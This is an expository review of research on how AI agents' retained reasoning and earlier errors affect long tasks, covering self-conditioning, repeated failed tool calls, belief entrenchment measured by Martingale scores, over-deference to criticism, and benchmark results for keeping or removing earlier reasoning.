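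Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect, called self-conditioning, comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including a history of wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues also connect self-conditioning with the snowballing of false claims.

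Like the planted thoughts described earlier, the edited answers were not the model's own. This matters less here because a bare number shows far fewer signs of another author than a paragraph of reasoning does.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to instruct the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

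The other remedy was to give Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it had, the longer it kept the total right. But this task suits a short memory unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. If the sales agent had only its last two steps, it would soon lose the comparison with the payment records, and with it the evidence that the excess was in European orders.

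To see whether self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled self-conditioning, for example when the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These percentages are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it, and nobody edited these histories to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

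### When the reasoning stays in the context

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that thinking fixes self-conditioning.

However, the researchers had removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so the history contained their old answers but not the reasoning behind them. Sinha and colleagues name this removal as one possible reason for the result. The other is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern was in the history. If the removal protected the models, an agent with persisted reasoning would lose that protection, so the experiment doesn't show that persisted reasoning is safe.

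An experiment in the same study's appendix comes closer to testing it. The researchers told Gemma3 models to think step by step, but the models stopped after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. The researchers therefore filled the history with program-written reasoning traces, some containing errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so written reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning.

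The researchers had doubts about this test and left it out of their main analysis. The error in a flawed trace can be in the lookup or the addition, and the two kinds may have different effects. Changing only the final answer would leave a trace that contradicts its own conclusion, and long traces quickly fill the context window. Gemma3 also lacks the training that might have protected the Qwen3 thinking models. A decisive experiment would keep a thinking model's own traces across turns and vary how many of them contain errors.

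Errors in the context can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 11 of these models by giving them a problem with one or two wrong solutions and telling them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B solved 65% without a wrong solution in the prompt, 41% with one and 30% with two. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% with one. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems and lost at most about six percentage points on three other sets of competition problems, while Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four.

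Qwen3 models thus ignored wrong answers in one study and followed wrong solutions in the other. This may be because a wrong solution to a competition problem contains a method, unlike an old running total, and the method can mislead a model that has already rejected the answer. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Calculations that the models wrote after a wrong attempt were closer to it in structure than those they wrote without one. The result with wrong solutions is the more worrying of the two for persisted reasoning, because a reasoning trace consists mostly of method. But the wrong solutions came from three open models and were placed in the prompt, so most of the tested models were not reading their own reasoning.

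*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested retention itself, without planting errors. The agent had to move unlocked files into an archive and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background event locked an unlocked file or unlocked a locked one. The agent was told which file had changed but had to work out from the history whether it was now locked. All the agent's commands and observations stayed in its context. Mouseli and Moayedi call each command a turn, which this report calls a step.

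Keeping Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning made almost no difference over 8 steps when the model also reasoned afresh at each step. Over 16 steps, it reduced the share of move and delete attempts that broke a file lock from 4.6% to 1.7%. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also reports gains from retained reasoning, of roughly 2% to 5% on a tool-calling benchmark.

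Retained notes led to more errors when the model stopped reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21. Overall, though, when the model did reason, having the notes made it more likely to act on the change.

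In the two-state model, this looks like a fall in e. The study provides less evidence about r, because there were so few violations that little wrong reasoning could carry forward. It also tested two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, in short episodes, whereas the worry about persisted reasoning is about runs of hundreds of steps.

### Wrong turns in conversations

The sales agent settled on a cause before it had enough information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this kind of mistake on a large scale. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the model usually had several attempts.

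Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several turns than when the model received it all at once. Dividing the instruction into pieces caused little of this drop, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times so they could measure a model's ability separately from its reliability. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but they often failed after a bad start. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing facts with assumptions, and then rely on that solution even after the user had supplied the real facts. The two reasoning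 models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies contained more assumptions.

A follow-up test isolated the effect of the earlier conversation. At the end of each conversation, the researchers restated every piece in one message and let the model try again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still about 14 points below the 90.9 it scored on the single list. The message and the list contained the same facts, so the earlier conversation accounts for the remaining gap.

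*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) separates the effect of a model's past replies from that of the user's messages by deleting the replies and keeping the messages. On split arithmetic problems like those of Laban and Hayashi, the models did worse when their past replies stayed in the context. In one case, a flawed line of reasoning persisted for several rounds and led the model to declare the problem impossible. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% of errors in such conversations to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. The range comes from classifying failures, which shows that the final mistake resembled an earlier one but not that the model would have succeeded without the earlier one.

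The most useful figures for the two-state model come from *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which scored the answers of 18 models at every turn of dialogues about videos. After giving a wrong answer once, a model abandoned it on the next turn 61.5% of the time. That rate fell to 44.4% after two turns in a row with the same wrong answer, 32.9% after three, and 23.5% after four or more.

If r stayed at 61.5%, about 2% of wrong answers would remain after four chances to change them, compared with 11% at the measured rates. Even the measured rates overstate recovery, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another. The decline in r may occur because repetition makes an answer harder to give up, or because the wrong answers that remain belong to the hardest questions. *The Cost of Conversation* acknowledges that both contribute to these figures.

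### Repeated calls and corrupted counters

Agents also get stuck in a more mechanical way, by repeating a command that has just failed. The usual design adds the failed call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that a model that reads the message will try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. If a is the failed call, o the error message and C the context before the attempt, Gumaan measured

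G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

where π is the probability that the model gives to writing the call. G should be positive, because seeing the failure should make the call less likely. It was negative for all six models. When they had to choose among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83% of it to the call's text being in the context. The models tended strongly to copy text they had just seen, and the error message did little to counteract this. Deleting the failed call returned the model to the context in which it had made the mistake, and it repeated the mistake even more often than when the failure stayed in the context.

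It is unclear how far this applies to the models behind current agents. When decoding always picked the most likely token, three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call word for word in 27% to 43% of cases, while Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B never did. Within a family, the larger model was less affected. Gumaan fitted a line to the results for the six models and estimated from it that the effect ends at 38 billion parameters, but warns against relying on this estimate because leaving out a single model moves it anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. In *SciAgentGym*, a benchmark of scientific tool use (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), weaker models often made redundant calls, while stronger ones recovered from their first errors.

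Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, estimates how much failed attempts at a task harm later attempts. If an agent's retries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, were independent, it would solve 98.6% of tasks within three tries. It actually solved 81.2%. Yang explains the gap by supposing that a failed attempt left in the context multiplies the error rate per step by 7.1. But differences in difficulty between tasks could produce nearly the same numbers. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on four fifths of the tasks and never on the rest would solve 76% on the first try and 80% within three, even if every retry began with a clean context. If it instead had a 76% chance on every task, independent tries would solve 98.6% within three.

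*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a case in which recovery is close to zero. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records and numbered each answer one higher than the last, with its own answers kept in the context. It never miscounted in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 answers.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs. The errors rarely went away. The rate of first errors, 0.0071 per record, implies that about 5,200 of the 8,000 answers came at or after the first miscount in their run, and 5,072 answers had the wrong number. The inserted text affected the adding up of figures in each record far less, if at all.

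In another test, without irrelevant text, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. The model continued from the false value in all 20 runs and still had not corrected it 20 records later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two records in all 20 runs.

This persistence differs from self-conditioning. After Serval's edit, the model kept adding one correctly, so it would have made no new errors under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule. Nothing indicated that the current value was wrong. An agent can therefore stay wrong for hundreds of steps without its error rate rising, and an evaluation that scores each step only against the previous one will miss this kind of error.

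In the ledger and running-sum examples, the model can't damage anything outside the text, whereas the sales agent edited a real file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value into a planning grid. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each moment with differently edited histories, and counted how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

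A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though this version also contained the right value. The grid still held the wrong entry, but the history now implied that there was nothing left to fix. Editing a past error out of the context may therefore reduce self-conditioning but also lower r if the error's effects remain.

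### Does success decay exponentially?

If errors occur at a constant rate and are never corrected, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument to claim that models generating text one token at a time are "doomed", but the data have turned out to be more complicated than the argument implies.

The main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's results well, but called the evidence only suggestive. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent has a half-life, so one that completes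 half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would always be about a third of its 50% horizon, and both would double at the same rate. In METR's 2025 data, both doubled about every seven months.

Agents recover from many errors, which is one objection to exponential decay. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help. In desktop tasks the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that corrected none.

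These figures also show that no single value of r describes an agent. When desktop agents corrected an error, they typically did so within two steps. If they corrected every error at that rate, almost none would remain after 20 steps, yet 45% lasted to the end of the recorded run. Agents seem to notice some errors almost at once, such as typing into the wrong field, and others hardly ever. The sales agent's belief about exchange rates is more like the second kind, since nothing on its screen contradicted it.

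Another objection is that only a few steps decide the outcome. If only 5 of 100 steps can ruin a task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 37% if every step counts. Pakhomov and colleagues note that a single early error often decides a failed run. Having few decisive steps makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts, but it also makes carrying an early conclusion forward riskier, because the error that decides the run may be one the agent rereads at every later step.

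Results from *SciAgentGym* fit these objections. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of tasks with up to three steps and 34.6% of those with eight or more. If its accuracy per step were constant, it would have solved at most 24% of the long tasks. The long and short tasks were different problems, though, so the comparison cannot establish how much recovery contributed to the higher-than-predicted success rate.

Later analyses of METR's data moved away from a constant rate as well. They fitted curves of the form

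S(t) = exp(−(t / c)^κ)

where S is the success rate on tasks of length t and c sets the scale. With κ = 1 the chance of failure per minute is constant, and with κ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, one such analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and in 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant rate. Taken at face value, the new curves mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, the opposite of what self-conditioning would produce.

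Zhao shows that a curve with κ below 1 doesn't have to mean that the failure rate falls within each task. Suppose the failure rate is 10% per minute on half of the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, and never changes within a task. The average starts at about 5%. After 30 minutes most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average has fallen to 0.6%. If the tasks differ enough in difficulty, κ can be below 1 even when the failure rate rises within every task.

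Repeated runs of the same task give further evidence on whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, the task length at which a single run succeeds half the time should be four times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In METR's data, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this ratio corresponds to a failure rate that rises roughly as the 0.6th power of the time elapsed in the task.

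That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with two open reasoning models in four experiments, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task was longer. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. An agent can therefore do worse on a long task from the start, before it has made any errors, and time horizons alone do not separate this effect from the damage done by its own mistakes.

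## Holding on to a conclusion after the evidence turns

When the analyst writes that the totals are still too high, the sales agent can give up its exchange-rate theory or keep it and look for another fault in the conversion code. People face the same choice, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s. They use the term "belief perseverance" for keeping a belief after losing the grounds for it.

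### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores the experimenters had fixed in advance. The experimenters then explained that the scores were false. The participants understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did, and expected to do better in future.

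In the second experiment, observers watched the scoring and the explanation that discredited the scores. They too kept judging the participants by those scores, so hurt or flattered pride cannot be the whole cause. When the experimenters also described belief perseverance, participants generally stopped misjudging their own ability.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested whether explanations make such beliefs persist. Stanford students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had chosen between risky and cautious options in a set of dilemmas. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter took risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Most of the students later learned that the experimenters had invented both cases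 and given other people cases showing the opposite link.

Finally, all the students gave their own estimates of how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. The table shows the average difference between the two estimates in the second experiment, in percentage points. A positive number means the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

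| What the students did | Cases in which the risk-taker succeeded | Cases in which the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases only | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Read them, then learned they were invented | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Read them, wrote an explanation, then learned they were invented | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

After the correction, the gap was less than half as large among students who had written nothing, but only about a sixth smaller among those who had written an explanation. Each average comes from ten students. No group in this experiment wrote an explanation without hearing the correction, so part of the difference may have arisen because writing an explanation strengthened the belief before the correction. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the experimenters that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship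 is negative".

Anderson and colleagues argue that people build an explanation to fit the evidence, but the explanation then no longer depends on that evidence. For example, the idea that a bold firefighter saves more lives is plausible whether or not the two men in the booklet exist. In the first experiment, the belief persisted more strongly in students who had written a general reason like this than in those who had only restated the two cases. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

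The sales agent's argument for the exchange rate is the same type of explanation, and it stays plausible even if the comparison with the payment records turns out to be faulty. The students had only their memory of what they had written, whereas an agent with persisted reasoning receives its explanation word for word at every later step.

The comparison between students and agents has limits. An operator can delete an agent's explanation from its context, which nobody can do with a student's memory. The students also lost all of their evidence at once, while an agent usually gets a result that counts against its theory but leaves the earlier support in place. Similar behaviour can also have different causes, and a model that sticks to an argument may just be continuing its text in the most typical way. The studies of people therefore suggest behaviour to look for in models, but researchers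 need to test models to find out whether they show it.

### When persistence counts as entrenchment

It is often reasonable to keep a belief when it is challenged. If the sales agent had checked fifty converted orders against the bank's published rates and found all fifty wrong, it would be right to keep blaming the exchange rate after one odd result. Anderson and colleagues say the same of people, and add that even a false case can remind someone of genuine evidence. They could still call their students' beliefs unwarranted, because the students had been randomly assigned to opposite cases and the two groups ended up with opposite theories that could not both be true.

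Entrenchment means holding a conclusion more firmly than the evidence warrants because one reached it earlier. To apply the definition, researchers need a standard for how far a belief should move. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, provides one. If b is the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim, then

E[ b_after | b_before = p ] = p

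A Bayesian who believes a claim with probability p must expect to believe it, on average, with the same probability after seeing the next piece of evidence.

Suppose the agent gives the exchange-rate theory a probability of 0.7 and plans to compare its rates with the bank's. If the theory is true, the comparison will show a mismatch 90% of the time, and if it is false, 20% of the time. The overall chance of a mismatch is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. By Bayes' rule, a mismatch should raise the agent's belief to 0.913, and a match should lower it to 0.226. The average is

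0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226 = 0.70

which is where the agent started. If it could foresee that its belief would average 0.8 after the test, it would already have a reason to believe the theory at 0.8. A single move from 0.7 to 0.913 is therefore perfectly rational. But if a reasoner's beliefs of 0.7 move to 0.8 on average over many questions, the reasoner is favouring what it already thought, and its beliefs are entrenched.

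### A test that needs no answer key

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether models entrench their views while they reason. A judge model, GPT-4o, rated on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly a model's text supported a claim at successive points in its reasoning. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

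Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb is the change in belief, and ε is the part of the change that the line leaves unexplained. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the earlier belief does not help predict the change. If it is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.05 more than a belief of 0.3 does, or falls by 0.05 less. The score misses a violation in which every belief rises by the same amount, because the slope is still zero.

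He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of task. The models forecast events, assessed opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to favour its first view.

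When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each figure is for one "reasoning step", meaning a stretch of a single chain. If the slope for opinions held for five steps, two beliefs that began 0.2 apart would end 0.33 apart. At the slope for forecasts, they would end 0.24 apart.

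Instructions made little difference to the average slope, which was 0.075 with no instruction, 0.072 when models were asked to think critically and 0.082 when they were told to favour the first view. Oddly, all three negative slopes came from that last instruction, when models judged papers. Debate between two copies of a model was another exception. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

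Sound reasoning can also produce a positive slope. The Bayesian rule concerns what a reasoner expects given its own beliefs, and it holds across real questions only if the first beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose that events to which a model first gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time. Good reasoning should then move those beliefs towards 80% on average, which would correct an overcautious first guess.

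The forecasting results count against this explanation, because steeper slopes went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Chain-of-thought set-ups with a slope near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse. The researchers did not find the same link for papers, which they attribute to the noise in acceptance decisions.

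Errors by the judge model are unlikely to have produced the positive slopes, because if the judge rates a belief too high at the start by chance, the belief will seem to fall afterwards, which lowers the slope. The larger limitation for agents is that He and colleagues studied how a model's beliefs change as it thinks without searching for new outside evidence. Their results show models becoming more convinced of a first view through their own reasoning, which is only part of what happens when a test result contradicts an agent's theory.

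### How a first belief shapes the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how an initial view gains strength. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's initial belief as the probability it gave to each answer before any reasoning, and called the belief strong when most of the probability was on one answer.

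On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B wrote shorter reasoning when its initial belief was strong. It used more of the text to explain one answer and less to argue against the others, and its reasoning more often supported the answer it had initially favoured. Relevant and explicit reasoning also had less effect on the final answer than when the initial belief was weak.

Part of this is sensible, since a question with an obvious answer needs less argument. The harm comes when the model is confident and wrong, and in those cases reasoning seldom corrected the answer. Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 71.1% to 69.0% when it reasoned first, while its accuracy on algebra problems rose from 21.7% to 34.3%.

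The researchers then gave each of two models the other's reasoning, on questions where that reasoning was complete enough to support an answer and the answer differed from the receiving model's first choice. Mistral-7B accepted the conclusion of OLMo2-7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its belief in its first choice was weak and 51% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%. The supplied reasoning could be complete and still wrong, so some of this resistance was probably justified. Wan and colleagues also studied a single short chain of reasoning, without the backtracking that later reasoning models learn in training.

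### Showing or hiding a model's own answer

The tests so far compare different questions or different degrees of confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, changed only whether a model could see its own earlier answer. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer.

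In the main tests, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They recorded each answer and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked each question again, with the first answer either left in the conversation or replaced by "xx". The second message also described an invented adviser model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The table shows how often Gemma's second answer differed from its first.

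| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Blanked out | About 12% (worked out from the other figures) | 0% |
| Opposite to the model's | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All cases | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The answer gave the model no new information, since the same weights had just produced it from the same question.

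Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple causes. The first was that the model copied the answer without considering the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes presented a wrong answer as its own. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but changed answers it had actually given only 8.8% of the time. The second was that text in the context outweighed knowledge stored in the weights. The effect was just as large with invented cities, when the context listed all the latitudes the model needed.

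The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 31.3% of the time when it could not. A Bayesian would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own earlier one, because only the other model's answer is new evidence. The result fits the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured.

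### Yielding too easily to criticism

The same experiment found a fault in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. At that rate it would drop from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Agreement, by contrast, raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

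Even when Gemma was told that the adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, it changed its hidden answer more than half of the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 70%, the threshold was 0.96. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer too much.

When the first answer was visible, the two biases partly cancelled out. After disagreement, Gemma was underconfident by 0.30 on average if it could not see its first answer, and overconfident by 0.09 if it could. Hiding an earlier answer therefore removes one bias but exposes the model to the other. Seeing its earlier conclusion may sometimes help an agent keep a correct diagnosis when the user mistakenly objects.

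GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see, but the visible text was a single letter with no reasoning. The result applies most directly to an agent that has lost its old reasoning but still has its old statements, such as the sales agent's message that it had corrected the exchange rate. The experiment does not show whether a full written argument would strengthen the effect, as it did in the firefighter study, or weaken it by giving the model something to find fault with.

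Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models showed no confirmation bias. They examined how a model weighs outside advice, whereas Wan and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict theirs, examined the arguments a model writes for itself. Both findings could be true, because a model could write one-sided arguments for its first answer and still abandon that answer as soon as somebody objects.

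Models can change many of their positions over longer conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the share rose to 72.7%.

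Reading also changed the models' positions, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. Some would have changed anyway, since Gemma revised about one hidden answer in eight when it learned nothing new.

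Moral and political questions rarely have agreed answers, so changing an answer after a good argument may be reasonable. One test suggests such arguments were not the main cause of the changes. The researchers picked a few texts and topics and blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts. DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but there were only 30 combinations of text and topic, so this was a drop from five changed answers to two.

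Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After the debates, 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's choices switched sides, compared with 24.9% of its stated positions, while GPT-5's choices changed less than its statements. Someone who reads only an agent's stated views could therefore misjudge how far its behaviour has shifted.

In these results, models stick to conclusions that appear as their own but give way to other text that argues or leans the opposite way, so not everything in the context strengthens a model's first opinion. Most of the evidence an agent meets is command output, which does not argue or lean either way. The agent has to work out for itself that the output counts against its theory.

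### Agents that gather evidence and ignore it

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents in that position. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell between these two kinds of task.

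To examine how the agents reasoned, the researchers took a balanced sample of traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate them. It marked each place where an agent stated a hypothesis, ran a test, gathered evidence, drew a judgement, updated a belief or committed to an answer, and then linked the related places. A program could then search the resulting graphs for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
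|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and designs no test of it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures describe poor scientific habits, and entrenchment is only one possible cause. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct doesn't need to revise it, but its trace still counts towards the 71%. Likewise, the 26% is a share of all traces, including those where nothing refuted the agent's belief. The share of traces with ignored evidence was highest in tasks with a known procedure, at 82%, although the best agents completed some of those tasks almost perfectly. Much of the ignored evidence may have been routine output that needed no response. In tasks that required hypotheses,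 where ignoring a result should matter most, the share was 60%.

The annotation seems sound. On 25 traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under study, and 25 traces are too few to show whether it labeled its own traces more leniently.

Ríos-García and colleagues also inserted parts of earlier runs into new ones, which comes closer to testing persisted reasoning. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed traces. They then started a new run with part of a saved trace already in the conversation, either its first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The program also replayed the tool calls, so the new run continued from the state the old one had reached.

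In the tasks with a known procedure, starting from one or two steps of a successful run raised the success rate above that of a fresh start. Starting from steps of a failed run had little effect in these tasks. One likely reason is that a wrong command in a well-defined procedure tends to produce an error message that the agent can act on. Another is that a failed run may have gone wrong late, after correct first steps.

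Agents identifying ions, working out molecular structures or planning syntheses improved only when they received nearly the whole trace of a successful run. Failed traces lowered performance by a similar amount in both agent designs the researchers tested. Finding the cause of a wrong sales total is more like these tasks than like a fixed procedure, so the good recovery seen in procedural work may not carry over.

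The two agent designs differed in how the model wrote its tool calls, and the choice between them accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that the researchers' statistical model explained. This figure provides little evidence about the effect of retaining old reasoning, because neither design tested removing it. The inserted traces do not isolate that effect either, because each one restored the earlier reasoning, the earlier actions and the state of the environment together, and any of the three could have helped or harmed the new run.

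## What happens when earlier reasoning is removed

To measure what an agent's earlier reasoning contributes, researchers have to delete it and leave everything else in place. Two developers have published such comparisons, and both report that their agents do better when the reasoning is kept.

### The developers' figures

MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model on five benchmarks, with and without earlier reasoning in the context:

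| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Gain from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | Help a simulated customer while following a company's rules | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Find facts on the web that are deliberately hard to locate | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that call for browsing, reading files and other tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
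| xBench | Answer questions that take many web searches | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

MiniMax attributes the gains to M2 not having to work out its plans, hypotheses and partial conclusions again at each step. It reports one score per condition and no margin of error. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs, so a gain of 2.2 points means 11 more bugs fixed, which could be due to chance. The 23-point gain on Tau² is much less likely to be.

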